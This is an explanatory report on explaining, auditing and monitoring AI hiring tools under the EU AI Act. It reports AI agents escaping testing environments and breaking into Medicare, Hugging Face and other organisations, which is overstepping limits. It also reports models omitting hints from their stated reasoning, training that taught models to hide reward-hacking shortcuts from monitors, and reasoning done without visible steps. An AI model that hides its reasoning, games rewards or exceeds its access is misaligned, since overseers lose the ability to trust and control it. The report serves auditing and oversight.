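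The proposed remedy is to test the model directly by changing the input and running it again. A general guarantee takes many runs, about 20,000 in the proposal's example of finding out whether a smooth model reacts to small changes in ten inputs. Checking the statement that an applicant would have scored 72 without a gap takes only one run.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues extend the criticism to other methods. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases. By this definition, SHAP values are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. Counterfactuals that merely state some change that would alter the decision are also uninformative for complex models. Günther and colleagues conclude that useful explanations of this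 kind are available for every case only if the model is already simple.

An applicant may be content with less. The sentence about the career gap is true of that exact change, however the model treats other cases. But it doesn't guarantee that a shorter gap would have helped a little, or that another applicant without a gap would be accepted. A provider can make an explanation more useful by saying how much the stated facts can vary before the outcome changes.

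### Whether explanations improve decisions

Showing recruiters the reasons for a score may not help them use it better. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, review 3,735 cases using a model's score, either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values. None of the versions reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a participant reporting greater confidence by about half. Recruiters' own opinions would therefore be a poor guide to whether the explanations help, as with the interface for checking AI agents.

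Some results are positive. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation helped. In the other, they judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations made little difference because they contained little that people could not already see. Similarly, a recruiter using the hiring tool with the CV on the screen learns little from "experience: +6", but would learn a lot from being told that the tool counted two years of experience when the CV lists six.

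Persuasive wording doesn't help people outperform an AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of participants who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among those who also saw neutral explanations, and lower among those who saw explanations designed for a particular level of persuasiveness.

Practice may matter more than the format. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found ten experiments in which participants got feedback on their performance. Recruiters get no such feedback on the people they reject.

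### The dispute over readable models

To avoid these problems, Rudin proposes using readable models for important decisions instead of explaining complicated ones after the fact. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell whether it is wrong in their case. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched every time could replace the model.

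Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on structured data with meaningful inputs. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, is equally accurate. The shorter model also reduces the chance of data-entry errors. If clerks have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 answers wrongly, 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

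Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read the models, they found errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

Later work explains why this might be common. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that a dataset often allows many models of about the same accuracy, so some of them are likely to be simple. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes a credit-scoring expert who found that models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well and that added complexity brought no gain. However, even 27 inputs are a lot to read.

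The claim is weaker for free text and images, as Rudin partly accepts. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep neural networks often achieve higher accuracy, and Lundberg and Lee made a similar point about large modern datasets. In a hiring tool that reads CVs, the final scoring step can be a table of points, but classifying "wages officer" as payroll experience probably needs a language model. Rudin's argument applies to the scoring step, but the company still has to test how well the language model reads the CVs.

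Another objection is that people don't always use readable models well. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes. That is a good reason to test the recruiters as well as the model, but recruiters using a complicated model with a SHAP chart would need the same test.

The hardest obstacle to remove is commercial. A supplier can hardly charge for each score if customers can calculate it on paper, and Rudin sees policy as the only way round this. An employer can still ask the supplier to compare the hiring tool with a readable version. If the readable version made 250 errors on the 2,000 test applications instead of 244, the difference would probably be due to chance, and the supplier would have to justify the complicated version on other grounds. That burden of proof seems right for decisions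 about people's jobs.

### Checking whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the score. A compliance team that can run the model can check this even if it can't inspect the model's internals.

| Check | How to run it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Add the contributions to the average and compare the total with the score | Wrong reasons, because SHAP values add up by design |
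| Repetition | Compute the explanation five times with new random samples and compare the top three reasons | A reason that is wrong every time |
| Removal | Replace the top inputs with typical values and see whether the score changes more than when random inputs are replaced | Errors that come from unrealistic combinations of inputs |
| Retention | Keep only the top inputs, replace the rest and see whether the score stays close | The same errors |
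| Known answer | Build a test model with a known rule and see whether the method finds the rule | Faults that appear only in the real model |
| Direct change | Make the change the letter describes and run the tool again | More important reasons that the letter leaves out |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the sum, removal and retention checks and warns that they measure different things, so a method can do well on one and badly on another. Some software condenses a similar test into one number. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a score from −1 to 1, where 1 means full agreement between the contributions and the changes in the prediction when the inputs change.

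The known-answer check is the best way to choose between explanation methods before release. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested several methods on artificial data and found that none was best in every case, so a method's popularity is a poor reason to pick it. To run the check, the company could build a model that uses only experience and reject any method that often names the career gap.

As with accuracy, the company should set the limits before it sees the results. It might require that, for 95% of a random sample of rejected applicants, the tool gives the same main reason in at least four of five runs. If the tool fails, the developers can use more background data or group related inputs. If that doesn't help, the letters should not claim to give the "main" reason.

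The company can run the direct check on every letter. The payroll applicant's notice said the applicant would score 72 points with five years of experience and 65 with a certificate, which takes two extra runs to confirm. To catch omissions, the software can also change the other inputs one at a time and list each change that would have led to an invitation. If removing a career gap is on that list and the letter mentions only experience, somebody should have to explain the choice.

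## Explanations from language models

Suppose the employer replaces the scoring tool with a language model that reads each CV, decides whether to invite the applicant and writes a reason for every rejection. One letter reads, "Your payroll experience is not recent enough for this post." This reason is specific enough for the applicant to compare with their CV, but it may have nothing to do with why the model rejected them.

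A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, each based on all the text so far. If a model assessing a CV writes "reject" before giving a reason, the reason can't have caused the decision. The model writes a reason that fits the CV and the word "reject". People who justify rejections in writing usually cite experience, not age, so the model is likely to do the same even if age affected its decision. Nothing in this process checks the reason against the computation that led to "reject".

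Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. That text can affect the decision because it becomes part of the model's input. But the CV is also part of the input, so a date of birth can influence the decision directly without appearing in the reasoning. Somebody therefore has to test whether the reasoning faithfully reflects how the model decided. An employer that skips this test can't know whether its letters describe the procedure "actually applied", as the EU Court of Justice requires for solely automated decisions.

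### Testing stated reasons with hints

To test faithfulness, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint.

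In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with public parameters, using 498 questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint.

The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. It depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. It also depended on the kind of hint, at 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. The six kinds of hint came from a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

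A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information, though final answers are also much shorter, which may explain part of the gap. For a rejected applicant, this is the most important result, because the letter they receive is a final answer, the less reliable of the two texts. The employer should keep the full reasoning in its logs. Some developers show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which an auditor can't treat as the original.

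These rates are rough. Young reports that three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a five-point lead isn't a good reason for an employer to choose one supplier's model over another unless both were graded the same way. The tests also used hints planted in exam questions, which are quite unlike an applicant's age in a CV, so the rates may be different in hiring.

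In another test, the tester deletes a step from the model's reasoning or inserts a mistake, then lets the model finish. If the employer removes the sentence about payroll experience from the reasoning and the model still rejects the applicant, that sentence was probably not decisive. Young cites earlier work on Claude models in which the effect of such changes varied considerably from task to task, so a good result on exam questions doesn't guarantee one on CVs.

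### Visible reasoning as evidence

A model's reasoning can help auditors find a widespread problem even when its faithfulness rate is low. Suppose age influenced ten rejections and the model mentions such influences 40% of the time. If the mentions are independent, the chance that all ten texts omit age is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so an auditor who reads them will almost certainly find at least one mention of age. An individual applicant can't rely on the reasoning in the same way, because their own letter has a 60% chance of omitting age.

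*Monitoring Monitorability* supports this use. It tested how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, and found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than those given only the model's actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A mention of age in the reasoning is therefore good grounds for an investigation, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model didn't use age.

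The calculation fails if the model systematically omits one kind of influence, and training can cause this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a good grade without doing the task properly) applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that its reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. According to the passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

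An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. The hiring company could create the same false impression by penalising its model for writing about age, because the model might stop mentioning age but keep rejecting older applicants. Auditors should therefore ask whether the developer has ever rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its reasoning.

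Models also need written reasoning less than they used to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is the need to work through hard problems in writing. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

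Judging a CV is a different task, but recruiters often do it in a few minutes, and the influences that worry an auditor, such as a foreign surname or a graduation year, are simpler still. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* reports that eleven models readily followed simple hints, but had to write out their reasoning when using a hint took real computation. A model might have to write out its reasoning to add up six overlapping periods of employment, but not to react to a name.

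OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to solve problems without written steps to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predicted text better could also solve more problems this way. Later training stages could make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. The study calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but concludes that written reasoning will become a weaker guide as models grow more capable. An employer that upgrades its model may therefore get better decisions with less reliable explanations, and cannot assume that a faithfulness rate measured on the old model holds for the new one.

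The trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It helped in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. In hiring, though, reasoning can be informative without being faithful. If a model rejected older applicants because of their age and wrote "outdated skills" every time, the phrase would predict the rejections perfectly but hide their cause.

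### Evidence from inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's parameters can look for causes that its written explanation omits. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as an applicant's sex, from the numbers the model computes internally. Young cites research that uses probes to look for information missing from the written reasoning about whether an answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

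To find out whether a model uses information such as race or sex, an auditor has to change the internal numbers that represent it and watch the decisions. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks did this for hiring in 2025. They found that adding realistic details, such as information about the company, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Telling the models not to discriminate didn't reliably prevent the gaps. When they removed the internal signals for race and sex from models whose parameters they could access, the gaps usually fell below one point. This is strong evidence that the signals had affected the decisions.

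Researchers can trace some computations step by step. In 2025, Anthropic researchers followed how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

These methods don't yet give a rejected applicant a complete and reliable account of the decision. A probe detects only what someone trained it to detect, and removing a signal for sex may leave related information, such as a career break, in place. Tracing how a model does one sum is also far simpler than tracing how it judges a three-page CV. Most employers rent a model over the internet and can't see its internals, so they need methods that don't require that access.

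### Paired CVs

The employer can still run paired tests, which extend the name-swapping test to other details of a CV. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses CVs that signal an applicant's group openly through the name or indirectly through an added award or role in an organisation.

Suppose the employer makes two copies of each of 1,000 CVs, then adds "treasurer of the women's rowing club" to one copy and "treasurer of the men's rowing club" to the other.

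| | Men's club: invited | Men's club: rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Women's club: invited** | 270 | 30 |
| **Women's club: rejected** | 60 | 640 |

The model invites 33% of the men's club versions and 30% of the women's. The impact ratio of 0.91 satisfies the four-fifths rule, but because the two versions in each pair have identical qualifications, the test can detect effects too small to violate the rule. The test uses only the 90 pairs in which the decisions differ. If the club made no difference, these pairs should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

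The employer can then check the reasoning in those pairs. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates this check for hiring, loans and university admissions. It reports a hidden bias when changing a detail shifts the decisions but the reasoning seldom mentions that detail (the cut-off is 30% of the texts). This cut-off is lenient, because a factor mentioned in 40% of the texts would not count as hidden, even though 60% omit it. To limit false alarms, the method requires stronger evidence when it tests more details.

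Paired tests can be very large. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) built 24,024 pairs from 6,006 job postings, with only the names differing. Even in a large test, it can be hard to decide what a difference means. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and had five models estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short assessment. Each model did this in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior one. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions.

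But the male and female versions also contained different descriptions, such as "decisive" and "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate for three of four models in the ordinary role, but for only one of four in the senior role. The jobs recommended for the male versions leaned only slightly more towards management, so a supplier that tested only the job recommendations would miss the difference in salary estimates.

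The wording of the instructions can also change the result, so the employer should test the finished product with its real job advertisements. But a paired test covers only the details somebody thought to vary, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently in use. The test also cannot settle an individual case, because about 30 of the 60 pairs that went against the women's club could be due to chance, and the table does not show which ones.

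### Repeated runs

Running the same CV through the model many times shows how much the decision depends on chance. If the model invites an applicant in 12 of 20 runs, two further runs would give different results about 48% of the time. A rejection letter that cites "insufficient payroll experience" would be misleading even if experience mattered, because the same experience was enough in most of the other runs. The employer could send such applications to a recruiter and let the model decide only those with consistent results.

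Developers can reduce the variation by making the model always choose the most likely next word, but Keita and colleagues note that identical requests can still return different outputs. Twenty runs also cost twenty times as much as one, so the employer might run every application three times and investigate only those with mixed results.

When an employer runs a language model several times on the same job application, it should compare the stated reasons as well as the decisions. If five runs all end in rejection but give four different reasons, the employer has no basis for choosing one to put in the rejection letter. Even matching reasons are limited evidence of why the model rejected the applicant, because a model that reacts to age could reject the same person twenty times and cite a lack of payroll experience each time.

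### Extracting facts and deciding by rule

A more thorough solution is to use the language model only to extract information, not to make the decision. The model reads the CV and fills in a short form with years of relevant experience, required skills and certificates. A readable table of points then determines who gets an interview and provides the reason given in the letter. Young describes a similar method that translates a question into program code and runs the code, which guarantees that the stated reasoning is what produced the answer.

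The facts on the form can still be wrong. If it has seven entries and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, about 13% of applications will contain at least one error. The employer can have the model quote the passage behind each entry, so that a recruiter can check it in seconds. The employer can also show applicants the completed form before the decision. Quotations make invented facts easier to spot than missed ones, so someone should also read a random sample of CVs in full.

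Bias can also enter at this stage. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines how a language model's summaries of CVs vary when only the applicant's name changes. Removing names before extraction helps, though clubs and schools can reveal much of the same information. The employer should also keep the points table out of the model's instructions, so that the model can't change "four years" to "five" to reach a particular result. Paired tests work well here because changing the name should leave every entry on the form the same.

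The method works better for hiring a payroll clerk than a head of design, because no short form can capture a designer's portfolio. Young makes the same point about open-ended reasoning, which nobody can translate into code. An employer will be tempted to add an entry like "overall impression, 0 to 10" for the model to fill in. If that entry is worth enough points to change who gets an interview, the language model is making the decision again, and the employer can't explain the score in the letter, only report it.

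## Monitoring, changes and incidents after release

The tests and explanations so far describe one version of the hiring tool and the people who applied while the company was testing it. Both can change after the sale. An employer might raise the threshold. A recession might bring in older applicants with longer careers, or applicants might start writing their CVs with a chatbot, so that the skills match no longer separates strong candidates from weak ones. The maker of a language model inside the tool might release a new version, or the scanning software that feeds the tool might start dropping second pages after an update. In the last two cases the hiring company hasn't changed its own product, and its technical file still describes the system as it was when it passed testing.

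### The monitoring plan

According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use, to check whether it still complies. They must follow a monitoring plan, which has to be included in the technical file. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. Since the summer's amendments, the Commission only has to issue guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the monitoring duty starts to apply to recruitment tools.

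Companies that want to start earlier can use a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). On its definition, a figure becomes an indicator only when somebody has set its normal range and worked out what it means if the figure leaves that range. The plan should also give the frequency of each check and the person responsible. For the hiring tool, it might look like this:

| Measure | Frequency | Alarm level | Response |
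|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 200 stored applications | Every night | More than two applications cross the threshold | The head of product pauses scoring until someone finds the cause |
| Applications with a page the tool could not read | Weekly | Above 3%, when 1% is normal | A developer checks the document reader |
| Impact ratio for women | Monthly | Below 0.4 once, or below 0.6 two months running | A developer compares the logs with earlier months and reads the affected applications |
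| Recall for men and women | Every six months | A gap of more than five points | The company corrects the tool or withdraws the version |
| Complaints | As they arrive | One credible report of discrimination | The head of product decides the same day whether it may be a serious incident |

Rescoring stored applications takes little effort and can detect very small changes in the software's behavior. The applications stay the same, so if their scores change, the software has changed. Rescoring cannot detect changes in the people who apply, so the company also needs live data.

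Recall is the hardest of these to monitor. AESIA gives the example of a system that recommends employees for promotion. Nobody can tell in real time whether the system was right to pass someone over, so AESIA suggests having managers assess a control sample of employees without it. The hiring company could likewise have a panel judge a random sample of applications without seeing the scores. The control sample is also useful for retraining. Retraining a system on promotions it recommended steadily reinforces its original pattern of recommendations, so AESIA proposes using the managers' decisions from the control sample instead.

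The company should also keep old test results. AESIA gives the example of a system that must be at least 98% accurate and scores 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.2% in three successive tests. The system passes each time, and only someone who sees all three results will notice the decline.

### Early alarms and false alarms

An employer with 200 applicants a month, 120 men and 80 women, would invite 36 men and about 18 women at the selection rates from the original test. The impact ratio is still 0.77, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 1.25. One month's figures are compatible with a tool that selects women at less than half the men's rate, and also with one that favours women. Pooling ten months of data gives 2,000 applicants and an interval from 0.66 to 0.89, which matches the precision of the original test.

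Waiting ten months also makes a sudden problem easier to miss. If a faulty update halved the women's selection rate in the tenth month, the pooled ratio would fall only from 0.77 to 0.73, and the employer might attribute that to chance. Monthly figures show such changes sooner, but the employer has to choose how low the ratio must fall before it acts.

| Alarm when the monthly ratio is below | False alarms if nothing has changed | Chance of catching a halved rate in the first month |
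|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | About one month in six | 93% |
| 0.4 | About one month in a hundred | 56% |

With the alarm at 0.6, the company has a nearly 90% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and people soon stop taking such alarms seriously. With the alarm at 0.4, it misses the faulty update in the first month more than 40% of the time. Requiring two months in a row below 0.6 is a reasonable compromise. This rule gives a false alarm in any given pair of months about 3% of the time, and it catches the halved rate within two months about 86% of the time. The plan above combines this rule with the one at 0.4, so that a very bad month gets attention at once.

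How a company responds to an alarm matters as much as the level that triggers it. The company can tolerate several false alarms a year if each one only means that a developer spends a day reading logs, but not if each one means that every customer loses access to the tool.

A provider with ten customers of this size could collect data on 2,000 applicants in a month. Article 72 mentions data from deployers but does not itself oblige them to share it, so the provider should require this in its contracts. It should also analyse each employer's data separately, because the combined figures would hide the effect of a badly chosen threshold at one of them.

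### When a change makes a new system

Changing a tool to fix a fault found through monitoring can create a legal duty, because the provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose.

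The European Commission's *Recital 128* page covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. This is slightly stricter than the article, which covers only changes that do affect compliance. A provider often can't know whether a change affects compliance until it has repeated its tests, and by then it has done much of the work of a new assessment.

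If a notified body certified the system, the provider must tell that body about such a change. According to AESIA's guide to conformity assessment, the body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. The hiring company assesses its own tool, so it makes this decision alone. It has reason to call a change minor, because a new assessment costs money and a significant change in design would end the exception for tools first sold before December 2027.

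#### Changes planned in advance

Some systems keep learning after the sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical file.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed this idea in more detail for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended modifications, gives a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application if it follows the protocol.

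The hiring company could write a similar plan. For example, it could commit to retraining the tool every six months on applications labelled by a panel, using the same 41 inputs. It would test each new version on applications the developers have not seen and release it only if recall is at least 80%, the gap between men and women is at most five points and the impact ratio is at least 0.8. Otherwise, it would keep using the old version.

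The FDA reads the plan before the device goes on sale, but nobody outside the hiring company has to read its plan. The company could therefore write "we may retrain the model to improve its performance" and treat every later version as foreseen. An authority that inspected the file should reject such a sentence because it doesn't distinguish planned changes from unplanned ones.

#### A philosophical test of sameness

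Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, connects these rules with the old philosophical puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank. On Ferrario's account, an AI system remains the same over time if three things stay the same: its function, the commitments that define proper functioning (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability), and the level at which it meets them.

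Ferrario's example is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces counterfactual explanations. The hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy remains stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but clinicians find the new explanations useless and want a full reassessment. Ferrario sides with the clinicians unless the provider's commitments already covered these changes, because the list of commitments has changed even though accuracy has not.

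This is useful because updates are often judged by accuracy alone. But requiring the same level is too strict if taken literally, since recall will differ by a point or two between any two tests. Ferrario also combines all the commitments into one level, so a gain in one can mask a loss in another, much as the F1-score masked the hiring tool's two ten-point gaps. Setting fixed limits for each commitment would avoid both problems.

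#### Three changes to the hiring tool

| Change | Under Article 3(23) | Under Ferrario's test |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the tool | Not substantial if the file planned it and the new version meets the limits; otherwise it depends on the tests | The same system if its commitments and its level are unchanged |
| An employer raises the threshold from 70 to 80 | Not substantial if the provider planned for it | The same system if the commitments cover both thresholds |
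| A supplier silently updates the language model that reads CVs | Substantial if nobody planned for it and it affects compliance | A new system if the level changes |

Unplanned retraining can be a substantial change even when it improves the tool. If recall for men rises from 84% to 88% and recall for women stays at 74%, the tool finds more qualified people overall, but the gap between the groups grows from 10 to 14 percentage points. A company that compared only the overall figures would release the new version without noticing the wider gap.

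After changing the threshold, the employer can rely on the provider's figures only if the new threshold is within the range the provider tested. The provider may have no figures for a threshold of 95.

The silent update is the most awkward case because Article 3(23) doesn't depend on who made the change. The hiring company could be selling an unassessed system without having changed anything itself. Rescoring the stored applications would reveal the update the next morning. A contractual right to stay on the old version during testing would prevent the problem.

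Agents make it even harder to know when to repeat tests, because an agent that keeps notes on past tasks may behave differently in June than in March without anyone having released a new version. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

### Reporting serious incidents

The AI Act defines a serious incident as a failure that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Four sets of rules on AI incidents have different deadlines.

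| Rules | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to the market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
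| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers to a state office | 72 hours |

These deadlines are outer limits. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, providers must report an incident as soon as they have established that their system probably caused it. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as one of the main purposes of reporting, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns across systems. With software, it can be unclear where an incident happened. If nobody knows, the draft uses the deployer's business location, according to the law firm Freshfields.

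For the hiring tool, a reportable incident would most likely be discrimination. For example, an employer might discover in March 2028 that the tool has been reading scanned foreign diplomas as blank pages since January and has rejected 30 people who should have been interviewed. If this breaches discrimination law, the company has at most 15 days to report it. If the fault has harmed applicants in several member states, it may count as a widespread infringement, which would shorten the limit to two days. The company can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

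Repairing the tool that afternoon could break the law, because until the provider has informed the authority, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The company should therefore tell its customers to stop using the tool, and it should keep a copy of the faulty version and send the report before it repairs anything. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. For a breach of fundamental rights, it must also inform bodies such as the national equality authority.

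It is less clear which other customers need the repair. Ferrario points out that the Act has no test for whether two separately sold versions of a stand-alone system are the same. If another company sells the hiring tool under its own name with a different screen layout, the authority has to work out whether the fault affects that product too.

### The OpenAI incidents as a test of the rules

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of this until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects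 minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

None of the four sets of rules clearly required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. Article 73 concerns high-risk systems in the EU, and its duties have not started. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, comes closest because it sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but those reports go to the AI Office in Brussels. SB 53 mostly covers only incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. Australia would have benefited more from a rule requiring developers to warn any organisation their agent had broken into than from a faster report to California.

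The deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware of an incident. A developer that seldom reads its agents' logs can report a breach three months after it happened and still meet the deadline. Making monitoring part of the reporting duty would fix this, because a company would have to explain when it found the incident and why it didn't find it sooner.

### Enforcement so far

Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, require providers to reduce risks, and impose fines. In September, a Commission spokesman said the office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall does little against an agent that has already broken into somebody's computers, but the threat of losing the European market gives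 developers a strong reason to cooperate.

In practice, the Commission has mostly asked questions. It first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October, it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily published documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

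In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Its questions, which Uuk lists, included how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's official position was that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

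An investigation would first have to settle whether the Act applies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute this, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research before putting them on the market. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The answer may depend on whether the models in question were already on sale. The Commission's position seems more sensible for a model that reaches the internet, since the exemption exists to let developers experiment freely on their own computers, not on those of another company such as Hugging Face.

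Even a successful investigation would depend heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. The figure of 19 incidents comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't tell whether it includes every incident. This is why the open letter that Uuk describes calls on the EU to verify developers' claims, including how much computing power they used. The letter also calls on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

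Some of this verification would take little work. If a developer's monitoring flagged 1,000 agent sessions and the developer reported 19 of them, an inspector could read 100 of the other 981, chosen at random. If the developer had left out 50 serious cases, the sample would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one. The inspector would need access to the logs and enough technical knowledge to recognise a break-in, and would miss anything the monitoring had not flagged.
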